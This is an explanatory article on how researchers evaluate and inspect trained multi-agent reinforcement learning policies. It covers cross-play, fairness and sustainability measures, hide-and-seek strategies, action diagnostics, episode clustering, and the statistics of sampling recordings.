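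Among the rest, the average cross-play score was 4.89 between seeds of the same version (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between versions (4.75 to 4.94), so there was no sign that partners from a different version were harder to work with. This supports the usual practice of testing with different seeds, at least for partners who use the same general method. The study covers one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one coordination method. The same researchers wrote all the versions, and independent teams might interpret a published method in ways the researchers did not try.

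Wolski and colleagues also point out a problem with averaging a whole matrix. In one version, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies. These three were 38% of the runs but took part in 36 of the 56 off-diagonal pairings, or 64%. A few bad runs can therefore pull a method's average cross-play score below what its typical runs would achieve. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers used each seed in only one pairing per version.

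Some training methods produce compatible policies without treating conventions specially. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, first trained a driving policy to imitate people in one city. They then let copies of it drive together in a simulator on another city's map. The reward favoured reaching the destination and penalised crashes and leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged the policy from straying far from the human-like original.

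The researchers tested five seeds in all 25 pairings. They did this at 19 checkpoints for the move from Boston to Singapore. The success rate in cross-play was always within 0.3 percentage points of the rate in self-play, and both were 94.3% at the best checkpoint. They attribute this to the shared human starting point, which would leave less room for each run to develop its own rules. Cross-play between policies trained without that starting point could test this explanation.

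Success fell, however, when the other cars replayed recorded human journeys instead of using the learned policy. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the policy had come to rely on others cooperating when it merged or gave way. But the recorded cars couldn't react at all, even to avoid a crash, so this test can't show whether success fell because human habits were different or because the cars didn't respond. Either way, success with other seeds did not guarantee equal success with a different kind of partner.

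### Teams that keep learning

A team can also change while its members stay the same, if its agents keep learning after the test. Abdallah studied 100 agents, arranged on a 10 × 10 grid, that had to share out tasks. Tasks arrived at the 16 agents in the middle. An agent could carry out a task itself or pass it to a neighbour, and messages took time to travel. Abdallah measured performance by the average time from a task's arrival to its completion.

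Abdallah compared two learning algorithms, WPL and GIGA-WoLF, over 200,000 time steps. Judging by the completion times, WPL settled quickly and GIGA-WoLF settled after about 75,000 steps. Abdallah then measured the entropy of the policies, which shows how evenly an agent spreads its choices:

$$H(\pi_x)=-\sum_{y}\pi_x(y)\log_2\pi_x(y)$$

Here πₓ is the probability that agent *x* sends a task to *y*. An agent that chooses equally among four options has an entropy of 2, and one that always makes the same choice has an entropy of 0. The average entropy had levelled off under WPL but was still falling under GIGA-WoLF, so the GIGA-WoLF agents' choices were still becoming more predictable.

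This prompted Abdallah to run the simulation for 600,000 steps. GIGA-WoLF's completion times began to worsen after about 250,000 steps, while its entropy kept falling. WPL remained stable on both measures.

Abdallah did not determine the cause. Agents may have been sending more and more of their tasks the same way, which would do little harm until some of the queues became overloaded. Freezing the GIGA-WoLF agents at 200,000 steps would have avoided the later decline. The experiment covers only one task and two algorithms, so it doesn't show how common such declines are.

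An agent's policy can also change while its entropy stays the same. If an agent switches from sending 90% of its tasks left and 10% right to the reverse, its entropy stays at about 0.47 bits. Comparing the action probabilities at successive checkpoints would reveal the switch. Falling entropy isn't always a bad sign, because an agent that has found the best choice should become more consistent.

### Unequal shares and depleted resources

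When agents have separate rewards and partly conflicting interests, researchers often add up the group's returns. This total is a reasonable measure if nobody cares who receives the reward or what condition the agents leave their surroundings in.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a game in which agents collect apples that regrow only near other apples. At each time step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples are close by, a 1% chance if only one or two are, and no chance if none are. If agents strip an area, no more apples grow there for the rest of the episode.

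The researchers argue that no single number can adequately describe such a group. Besides the total reward, they measure equality, *E*, and sustainability, *S*:

$$E=1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_{i}R_i},\qquad S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}t_i$$

*N* is the number of agents, *R* is an agent's return, and *t* is the average time step at which that agent receives a reward. The fraction in the first formula is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when all returns are the same and 1/*N* when one agent receives all the reward.

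For example, suppose three groups of four agents each collect 40 apples in an episode of 1,000 steps:

| Apples per agent | When they collect them | Total | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | Throughout the episode | 40 | 1 | About 500 |
| 37, 1, 1, 1 | Throughout the episode | 40 | 0.325 | About 500 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | In the first 200 steps | 40 | 1 | About 100 |

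The first and third groups may be equally productive only over the length of the original test. If the third group has stripped the orchard, its total would still be 40 in an episode twice as long, while the first group could reach 80.

The sustainability measure can mislead because it gives every agent equal weight. Suppose one of two agents eats 99 apples in the first 100 steps and the other eats the last apple at step 950. Their average times are about 50 and 950, so sustainability is about 500, even though the orchard was nearly bare after 100 steps. Counting the apples that remain at each step would avoid this problem.

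Perolat and colleagues found that a group can reach the same total in very different ways in one training run. At first the agents moved at random, apples stayed plentiful, and the total was close to the highest it would reach. After about 900 episodes, the agents harvested so efficiently that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

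From about episode 1,500, the total recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level, and sustainability recovered too. Each agent had a beam that could remove another from the game for 25 steps, and the agents had learned to use it on their rivals rather than hold back. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a later paper that uses a version of this game, describes the outcome as exclusion of competitors, not voluntary restraint.

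Total reward and the sustainability score would not have distinguished the final stage from the peaceful beginning. The researchers detected the difference with a fourth measure, called peace, which is the average number of agents not serving a time-out. They also watched recordings of each stage.

The map's layout affected which agents benefited. Where walls left each area with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Maps with more entrances or no walls produced more equal results.

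Different measures can also rank training methods differently. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) compares three methods on a version of the apple game called Harvest. The new method had the highest total reward, at 134.33, but MAPPO had the lowest inequality. The paper combines the two measures by multiplying total reward by equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient), and the new method scores highest. A total of 100 with an equality of 0.9 would beat a total of 160 with an equality of 0.5, so the ranking depends on a choice about how much weight to give equality. The paper calls the score a sustainability index, although it doesn't include when apples are harvested or how many are left.

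Group averages can hide differences between types of agent. In *Fairness over Equality* (2026), agents in Harvest receive different rewards for apples, so the paper reports returns, sustainability and beam use separately for each type.

Returns can be equal even when the work is divided unequally. In a related game, Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing directly. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) therefore measures how much work the agents put into the common good and how evenly they share that work.

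*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure in new versions of both games, with language models as the agents. Its effective number of cleaners is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the work. This is 5 if five agents clean equally, and 2 if two of them split all the work evenly. The number fell over repeated trials for nearly every model, but this alone doesn't show that agents were shirking, because a team may benefit from letting its best cleaners specialise. Guo and colleagues therefore also looked at the total amount of cleaning. Two models kept both cleaning and returns high, while four others cleaned less in later trials and had lower returns.

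## How are policies inspected across many environment instances?

To find out what trained agents do, researchers need recordings that cover more than a few convenient episodes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the checkpoints under test, so that nothing changes during the test.
2. Draw the environment instances by a rule written down beforehand.
3. Decide whether the agents sample their actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one.
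4. Run the episodes and record states and actions, together with the checkpoint, instance and seed.
5. Watch the recordings, count events in them, or sort them into clusters.

### Preparing the recordings

A training log can't replace a frozen checkpoint. Many programs log the average return of recent training episodes. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a paper on testing single agents in games with randomly generated levels, points out that this average mixes several versions of the policy and doesn't measure any single one. A video assembled from training episodes has the same problem.

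The researcher also has to choose which checkpoint to freeze. Gorsane and colleagues recommend the best joint policy found during training, tested on 320 episodes instead of the usual 32. This makes sense for someone who will deploy the best policies, but a fixed rule, such as always taking the last checkpoint, better shows what training usually produces.

The choice of instances can change a result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published data from 14 StarCraft maps, on which QMIX outperformed VDN. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a selection much like those in other papers, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned more from the same amount of experience. They compared scores, but a convenient choice of maps could also distort a count of how often policies show a behaviour.

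In the ProcGen paper, every policy faces the same three random draws of levels, with 128 episodes per draw. An agent that picks its actions at random plays the same levels for comparison. This comparison also helps researchers interpret behaviour, because two foraging robots that wander at random will sometimes stand beside the same apple. A count of joint visits means little until a researcher knows how often they happen by chance.

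Whether a policy's actions are sampled or the most likely one is always taken matters most when the policy gives several actions similar probabilities. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow aisle, and each waits with probability 0.55 and goes with probability 0.45. If they sample their actions, exactly one of them goes with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.5, at each step, so they soon get past each other. If they always take the most likely action, both wait forever, and a viewer would report a deadlock that hardly ever happens when the trained policies are sampled. The ProcGen paper advises checking the code to see which rule is used, because a test program can be labeled deterministic and still sample at every step.

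### Watching hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiment in which agents exploited the simulated physics shows what watching can achieve. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers at OpenAI. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers couldn't move and nobody received a reward. Nothing in the reward encouraged the agents to touch the objects, but they learned six strategies in turn:

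| Strategy | First seen after about | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | The start | Hiders flee and seekers follow |
| Fort building | 25 million episodes | Hiders lock boxes together into a shelter |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers climb a ramp and jump in |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps far away |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
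| Surf defence | Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

The dates are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues give 132 million episodes for reaching ramp defence.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" plots the reward for three training runs and marks the strategies on the curve. Because one team's gain is the other's loss, a fall in the hiders' reward means that the balance has shifted towards the seekers. But the reward doesn't show whether the seekers have improved or the hiders have got worse, or whether seekers are riding boxes.

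In one case, the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned surf defence, so from the reward curve alone it would have looked as if they had found no answer to box surfing. Baker and colleagues think the reward kept falling because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

The researchers also considered Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses. These can show that new policies beat old ones, but not whether they do so with a new strategy or a better version of the old one. Other measures tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many objects the agents locked. Fort building and surf defence were visible in the lock counts because the hiders locked more boxes during the preparation time. Box surfing only slightly increased box movement, and the distance a box moved doesn't show its direction or who was standing on it.

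Watching can reveal behaviour that no one thought to count. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy, but agents went on to learn box surfing, which was possible only because an agent's movement action pushes it along even when it is standing on a box it is holding. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move and walled them in with boxes, which a program that looked for forts around the food would have missed.

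A viewer has to choose which episodes to watch, and those episodes may not be typical. The viewer also has to decide where one strategy ends and another begins. The findings also depend on the instances used in training. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, only four of the six strategies appeared, and with no walls and one agent per team, only two did. The sequence of strategies therefore results from this training method in this range of environments.

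### Testing whether a skill carries over

Baker and colleagues expected that watching policies would become impractical as environments grew, so they proposed transfer tests. They took a network trained on hide-and-seek, reset its final layer and trained it on a new single-agent task. They compared it with a network trained from scratch and with one first trained to explore through rewards for reaching situations it had rarely seen.

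| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many of six boxes went left or right behind walls | Slightly worse than exploration |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
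| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slower to learn |

(In object counting, the researchers kept the policy frozen and trained only a new output that made the prediction.)

The shelter result is surprising, since these agents had spent hundreds of millions of episodes in a game that rewarded good shelters. In its account of the work, OpenAI writes that the recordings show the agents had learned to place objects precisely, but that they couldn't use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of further training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network stores skills in an entangled form that makes them hard to reuse.

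The test also differed from the game in that the agent worked alone, nobody was looking for it, and its reward depended on how many simulated rays reached the cylinder. So the result doesn't contradict the recordings, but it shows that "the agents can build shelters" is too broad a description of the behavior recorded.

The researchers also ran the tests on policies saved during each of the six phases. Performance on lock and return rose steadily, and the last policy did 20% better than the first. In object counting, the policy from the running-and-chasing phase did best, and later policies lost the ability. In the two building tests, the phase made little difference, and a policy from before any tool use did about as well as the later ones. These tests, most of them with three seeds, don't support the conclusion that the agents got steadily better at handling objects, which a viewer might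 reasonably have drawn from watching six increasingly elaborate strategies.

Return can still usefully test a behaviour if the researcher changes the right part of the environment. Baker and colleagues put frozen policies into games with more hiders, ramps or boxes than in training, which makes it harder to build a safe shelter. The hiders' reward declined only gradually, which suggests that their shelter building didn't depend on the exact numbers used in training.

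### Counting actions

Counting takes less effort than watching, and a program can do it for every episode. *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes three measures that work with many training methods.

The first is policy entropy, which Abdallah had used to study agents sharing out tasks.

The second measure, update divergence, detects the reversals of preference that entropy misses. It compares an agent's current policy π with an older version π′ at the same observation *o*:

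$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi'(a\mid o)}$$

This is zero if the probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. For an agent that goes from 90% left and 10% right to the reverse, it is 2.5 bits.

Update divergence measures how fast a policy changes, so it can miss a slow drift. If the same agent makes the switch in 80 steps of one percentage point, no single step has a divergence above 0.001 bits. Comparing each policy with one fixed early checkpoint would reveal the drift.

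The divergence formula gives a low value for any policy that barely changes, even an unpredictable one, although Khlifi and colleagues interpret low divergence as a sign that a policy is becoming predictable. A player who always chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability has zero divergence, but no one can predict the next move. Entropy and divergence are more informative together.

The third measure, which they call task switching, is meant to show how often an agent uses each action during testing. They count the uses of each action and put the counts through a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities. If *n* with subscript *k* is the number of times the agent chose action *k*, the result is

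$$\mathcal{T}_k=\frac{e^{n_k}}{\sum_j e^{n_j}}$$

Because the counts are exponents, this formula exaggerates small differences enormously. Here is what it gives for an agent with two actions:

| Times the agent chose each action | Actual shares | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 15 | 57% and 43% | 99.3% and 0.7% |
| 40 and 30 | 57% and 43% | 99.995% and 0.005% |
| 1,005 and 1,000 | 50.1% and 49.9% | 99.3% and 0.7% |

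The result depends on the difference between the counts, not their ratio. A longer test therefore makes the same policy look more one-sided, and an agent that uses two actions almost equally can appear to use only one.

The code behind the published plots may not match the formula. If it divides the counts by their total first, the error is in the opposite direction, and 20 against 15 becomes 54% against 46%. Either way, plain shares would be easier to read. The name is also misleading, because adding up the actions discards their order. An agent that alternates between two actions gets the same result as one that switches once, halfway through.

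Khlifi and colleagues applied the measures to level-based foraging and a simulated warehouse. With ten seeds per method, MAA2C almost certainly outperformed MAPPO in foraging. MAPPO builds on the same approach but limits how far each update can move the policy. To explain the result, the researchers plotted entropy, divergence and action use for one foraging task. MAA2C's policies kept changing, while MAPPO's seemed stuck for over a million steps and favoured one direction of movement. The researchers suggest that the limit on updates trapped MAPPO's policies early.

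These behavioural plots come from a single seed, so the explanation doesn't have the support of the ten seeds used for the scores. The apparent preference for one direction also depends on the softmax formula. Retraining MAPPO with different limits would test the suggested cause more directly.

In the warehouse, MAPPO and MAA2C used action 0 heavily, which means "do nothing" in the foraging game. Methods that learn a value for each action, such as IQL, hardly learned the task at all. Researchers had blamed rare rewards, but Khlifi and colleagues suggest that these methods also failed to learn when to use action 0. This gives researchers something specific to investigate, but the failure to learn the task could instead explain the failure to learn when to use action 0, since robots may have little reason to wait for each other until they can make deliveries.

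Researchers have to choose the observations before using these measures. A policy may strongly favor one action when the robot is beside an apple but not when it is in an empty corner, so average entropy depends on how often each situation occurs. Researchers also have to choose how far apart the compared policies are. Action shares require a short list of possible actions, which a robot arm with continuous movements doesn't have.

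### Thousands of measures per game

Hawili, Altmann, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2026) count far more in *MARL-BattleGrounds*. In their game, two teams of five fight on maps with obstacles. Each team has a mage, a warrior, a hunter, a rogue and a priest, with complementary abilities (only the priest can heal, for example). The software can record 11,192 numbers per game, 81% of which concern who did what to whom, such as how much the priest healed each teammate. Researchers collect these numbers from frozen checkpoints after training. If a count looks odd, they can look for the cause by stepping through the game in a replay viewer, which shows either the whole map or only what one agent could see.

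Agents train on 42 maps, researchers select checkpoints on five others, and the final tests use another five. In the first tournament, each pair of entrants played 200 games, 40 on each test map. The games came in pairs that differed only in which end of the map each team started from, so neither team benefited from a better position.

During development, the measures showed that teams hid in their home zone and that most of the priest's healing went to teammates already at full health. Hawili and colleagues used these findings to shape the training reward, which penalises agents for standing in their home zone and counts only healing that restores missing health.

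The measures can also help explain a low cross-play score. The researchers took the tournament's winning team, trained with a version of IPPO, and replaced one member with the same character from a team trained by another method. In 24 of 25 cases, the team's score fell by between 0.8 and 7.2 points per game. The recorded positions suggest a reason. For a given character, the farther the newcomer stood from its teammates, the more points the team lost, with an average rank correlation of −0.84. Healing and several protective effects work only at short range, and the other four agents barely changed position. No one tested whether moving the newcomer closer would have helped.

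Even a large count of seemingly coordinated actions can arise by chance. The game's lead developer, an expert player, controlled all five characters and won all three games against the winning learned team. Each character has one especially powerful ability, and 89% of the developer's uses came within four steps of a teammate's, compared with 57% of the learned team's. When Hawili and colleagues shifted each learned agent's uses by a random number of steps, about 60% still fell that close together, so the agents' timing was no better than chance.

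Recording everything also makes it easy to find patterns that aren't real. Hawili and colleagues compared 138 team measures with the Elo ratings of nine entrants. Even if none of the measures were related to strength, about seven would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, one measure remained, the share of kills that came from the warrior's special ability. It was 14% for the three teams with hand-written rules and 3% to 4% for the six learned teams.

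Since the hand-written teams were also the three weakest, that measure may distinguish hand-written teams from learned ones without explaining why some teams are stronger. The researchers describe the other trends as exploratory, including the rise in the share of healing that restored missing health, from 46% in the lowest-rated team to 81% in the highest. A new tournament could test whether that trend holds if someone names the measure in advance.

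### Sorting episodes into clusters

Clustering doesn't require a researcher to name the events of interest. MOHBA, Omidshafiei and colleagues' program for mapping recorded episodes, first compresses each episode into short lists of numbers called latent variables. One list, *z*, describes the group's behaviour, and each agent *i* has its own list, *zⁱ*. In the experiments, each list had four or eight numbers.

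The program then tries to reproduce every agent's actions from the current state and that agent's list. Because the state is already available, the list is most useful when it captures what the state leaves open, such as which hill an agent prefers. Training maximises

$$J=R-\beta\,(L+G)$$

where, for a recorded episode τ,

$$\begin{aligned}
R&=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i}\log \pi^i(a_t^i\mid s_t,z^i)\Big]\\
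L&=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z^i\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z^i\mid z)\big)\Big]\\
G&=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

*R* is high when the reproduced policies assign high probability to the actions the agents actually took. Without *R*, the lists could be unrelated to the agents' behaviour.

*L* compares *q*, what the program infers about an agent from the episode, with *p*, what it would predict from the group's list. It uses the same divergence as Khlifi and colleagues' update measure. Keeping *L* small links the two levels, so the group's list has to contain information about what its members do.

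*G* keeps the group's lists close to an overall pattern that the program learns from all the episodes. This pattern is a mixture of eight bell-shaped distributions, which encourages similar episodes to cluster. The weight β sets how much *L* and *G* count relative to accurate reproduction. Raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 tended to make the clusters overlap more.

In the three-hill experiment, Omidshafiei and colleagues saved 25,000 episodes, 500 from each of 50 training runs, spread evenly over training. Each agent's map had three main clusters, and those the researchers examined matched a preference for a particular hill. The group's map separated episodes in which all three agents climbed the same hill from those in which they split up. It also had a cluster from early training, before the agents had settled on any hill.

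Three agents with three hills each can settle in 27 different ways. The clusters separate these outcomes, most of which can't be told apart by return because the hills are equally far from the start. But 50 runs is fewer than two per outcome on average, too few to show how often training leads to each one.

A second experiment, also with 50 runs, shows the benefit of keeping separate lists for each agent. Two agents earned the same reward if both went to region A or if one went to A and the other to B. In one run, the group kept switching between two of these solutions. The individual maps showed that one agent behaved consistently while the other kept changing its behavior.

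In a harder task, four agents each controlled one leg of a simulated ant. When the researchers looked at the episodes from one cluster with a middling return, they found that one agent had learned a reasonably good gait and the other three weren't moving. The return alone could also have meant that all four legs worked moderately well.

The program didn't use rewards, but its lists contain some information about them. The researchers divided the three-hill episodes into five classes by total return and trained a small network to predict the class from the group's list alone. It was right for 61% of the episodes held back for testing, compared with 20% for random guessing.

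Before clustering, the researcher still has to choose which parts of the state to record, which checkpoints to include, how long to make the lists and what value to give β. In a task with a simulated running animal, longer lists tended to produce more clusters, but Omidshafiei and colleagues found that the main clusters remained under most changes of settings.

The number of clusters may also be a choice, since the researchers measured tightness using a standard method that returns as many clusters as the user requests. In the three-hill data, the average distance between an episode and the centre of its cluster fell from 0.46 with four clusters to 0.31 with eight and 0.17 with sixteen. Adding clusters generally makes them look tighter, so this measure can't show how many kinds of behaviour there are. A simpler program without separate lists for each agent produced clusters about as tight,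 at 0.18 with sixteen, but its error in predicting actions was 6.9, compared with 1.3 for MOHBA.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also compared the program's clusters with human labels. They used four hide-and-seek checkpoints that OpenAI had published and labelled: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They recorded 100 episodes from each, with two hiders and two seekers, and gave the program the mixed recordings without the labels. When they coloured the map by label, the clusters matched the labels well. Ramp defence lay slightly closer to fort building than to ramp use, perhaps because seekers have trouble reaching the hiders in both ramp defence and fort building.

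This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the match by eye and gave no score for it. They also labelled checkpoints rather than single episodes. The four networks may differ in many small ways, such as how their agents turn or how fast they move, and a program that grouped episodes by those differences would produce an equally good match. Labelling each episode separately and including several checkpoints for each strategy would show whether the program was grouping episodes by strategy. The test also left out box surfing, the strategy that had surprised the people watching.

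## Has the viewer seen a fair sample of what the policy does?

Researchers work from a sample whether they watch recordings, count events or sort episodes into clusters. A policy could produce an enormous number of episodes, of which researchers record some and a viewer usually watches only a few. How much the viewer can learn about the rest depends on how many episodes they watch and how those episodes were chosen.

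### How a sample becomes unrepresentative

Hand-picked clips are the most familiar problem. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, a paper on summarising agents' behaviour, Amir and Amir (2018) mention sports scouting videos, which often show only a player's successes. Researchers can do the same with agents. If two robots cooperate in 10% of episodes, a researcher with 100 recordings has about ten that show cooperation, and showing only three of those would make cooperation look routine.

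The bias can be unintentional. Amir and Amir showed people the opening moments of games by different Pac-Man agents and asked which agent they would choose to play for them. The clips were especially misleading about the two agents that differed most in skill. Viewers' comments suggest that the better agent took more risks early, so it looked as if it would soon lose.

Choosing a favourite checkpoint also selects for luck. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 75% and a researcher tests each one in 50 episodes, the best of the 20 results will average about 86%. *CuraEval* (2026), a study of which demonstrations robots should learn from, cites a published method that took the best of 20 checkpoints with 50 episodes each. In *CuraEval*'s own results, training on 75% of the demonstrations, selected by length, seemed to raise success on one task from 76.7% to 86.7% when a similar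 rule picked the best checkpoint. With the final checkpoint and 200 test episodes, success was 80.5% with all the demonstrations and 79.5% with the selection. The number of episodes and the evaluation seed also changed, so the choice of checkpoint may not explain the whole reversal.

Multi-agent papers also report results from the best point in training. *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested teams at 41 points during training, averaged the results over five seeds at each point, and reported the highest of those averages. It also reported the average over all 41 points, so readers can see how far the best result was from the typical one.

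The last checkpoint can be unusual as well. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained single agents on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. They estimated the return of every policy produced during training from 500 fixed starting situations. In a two-legged walking task, the current policy's return was typically 44% of the way down from the best so far to the average, compared with 2% in a lunar landing task. Videos of the best and last checkpoints could therefore show quite different behaviour.

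Researchers can still choose the best checkpoint if they then evaluate it on new episodes. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a computer terminal, picks checkpoints with one set of tasks and reports their scores on another.

A viewer may learn little from a large sample of episodes if they are easy or vary little. *SMACv2* (2022) describes StarCraft teams that were trained without any observations of the battle and still learned good policies on all but four of the standard maps. The battles vary so little that a team can often do well without reacting to anything, so a hundred recordings may never show what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out the extreme case, in which an agent that always takes its top-rated action in an Atari game without randomness plays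 100 identical games. Its remedy is to start the agent from 100 different situations.

Recording a policy with action noise switched off can hide how fragile it is. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compares learning agents with the Brute, a method that relies on the game responding identically every time. In the Atari game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points without noise, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural network agent. When the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each step, the Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

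The right amount of randomness in a test depends on how people will use the policy. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its agents after they stop learning but keeps the randomness of their actions at a fixed level, so its measurements describe agents that act with that much randomness.

### What it means never to see a behaviour

Suppose a viewer watches 20 episodes and never sees two robots collide. If collisions occur independently in a share *p* of episodes, each episode has a probability of 1 − *p* of containing none. The probability that *n* episodes all contain none is

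$$\Pr(\text{none in } n)=(1-p)^n$$

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the recordings at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well once *n* is above about 20.

| Episodes without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
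| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the true collision rate were 14% per episode, a viewer would still have a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 20 episodes. The probability that the rate is below 14% also depends on how likely collisions seemed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Serious failures can be too rare for a viewer to expect to see. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues studied simulated humanoids that had learned to stand in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). A typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random test episodes, about as many as its training took, would have a 6.5% chance of missing every fall.

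The formula gives too low a limit when episodes resemble each other. Suppose the 100 episodes consist of five layouts with 20 episodes each, and the layout alone determines whether the robots collide. The viewer has seen only five independent cases, so the limit is 45%, not 3%. Viewers also overlook some collisions, which raises the limit. If they notice only 80% of the episodes with collisions, a collision rate of up to about 17% is still possible after they see none in 20 episodes.

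Extra episodes from a checkpoint show only how that checkpoint behaves. The error bars in *Credit Where It Matters*, for example, come from repeated tests of one checkpoint, so they don't include differences between training runs. A viewer can also miss a behaviour because there were too few training runs, and the chance of that has to be calculated separately.

### Random clips and informative clips

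Random clips are the right basis for estimating how often something happens, but most may be dull. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour. A viewer would learn more from seeing another car cut in front of it.

Their program, HIGHLIGHTS, looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. It defines the importance of a situation *s* as

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

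where *Q* is the agent's own estimate of the future reward from taking action *a*. If every action leads to much the same reward, the importance is close to zero. The program ran 50 Pac-Man games for each agent and kept five clips of 40 steps around the most important moments, with gaps so that clips didn't overlap.

Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Viewers saw clips of two agents at a time, without the scores, and earned a bonus for choosing the better one. In the first study, with 40 people, the odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with highlights as with opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Multiplying the odds by 2.4 would take a viewer from 50% correct to about 70%.

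A second study, with 48 people, tested highlights that avoid repeating similar situations. With these, the odds of telling apart the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to distinguish, were 4.2 times as high as with ordinary highlights.

Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second study, they chose the better agent more often with ordinary highlights than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people don't realise what a short summary has left out.

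Highlights also distort frequencies by design. If ghosts catch Pac-Man in an unusual way in one of 50 games, that capture might fill one of the five clips, so something that happens in 2% of games takes up 20% of the summary. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely the situations are. The program also relies on the agent's own estimates. A poorly trained agent may rate a deadly corner as harmless, and the program would then leave it out. A researcher can avoid both problems by showing a random set of clips beside the highlights and labelling each set.

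Highlights chosen separately for each agent are less useful for comparing two agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) explains that agents of very different ability may act alike in the moments both rate as important, so it shows situations in which they would act differently. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) extends this approach to scenarios with several agents, using an adaptive search to find contrasting examples. These examples help a viewer see how two policies differ, but they make the differences look more frequent than they are.

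Other researchers have replaced the clips with text. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with highlight videos by asking people to match each summary to one of three agents: one that pursues its goal, one that is short-sighted and one that acts at random. This test measures whether people can identify an agent from a summary, which is easier than predicting what the agent will do next.

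### Summaries of several agents

When there are several agents, a viewer also has to follow which ones work together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) studied this problem in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using robots that rescue victims, fight fires and clear obstacles. Their program reduces recorded episodes to a network of simplified situations and estimates the probability of moving from one to another. It then finds the most probable path to completing every task and charts which robots did what and in what order.

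In the study, 116 people answered questions about the robots. People averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with the chart and 0.9 with an animation of the same path. Since both formats showed the same behaviour, the difference came from the presentation. People can watch a team do a task and still fail to work out which robots it required.

The chart also has a sampling problem, because its path has to end with every task complete, so it shows a success even if the team often fails. Even the most probable path may be rare. In one setting with five robots, it passed through 24 situations. If each of the 23 steps between them had a probability of 0.9, the whole path would occur in about 9% of episodes.

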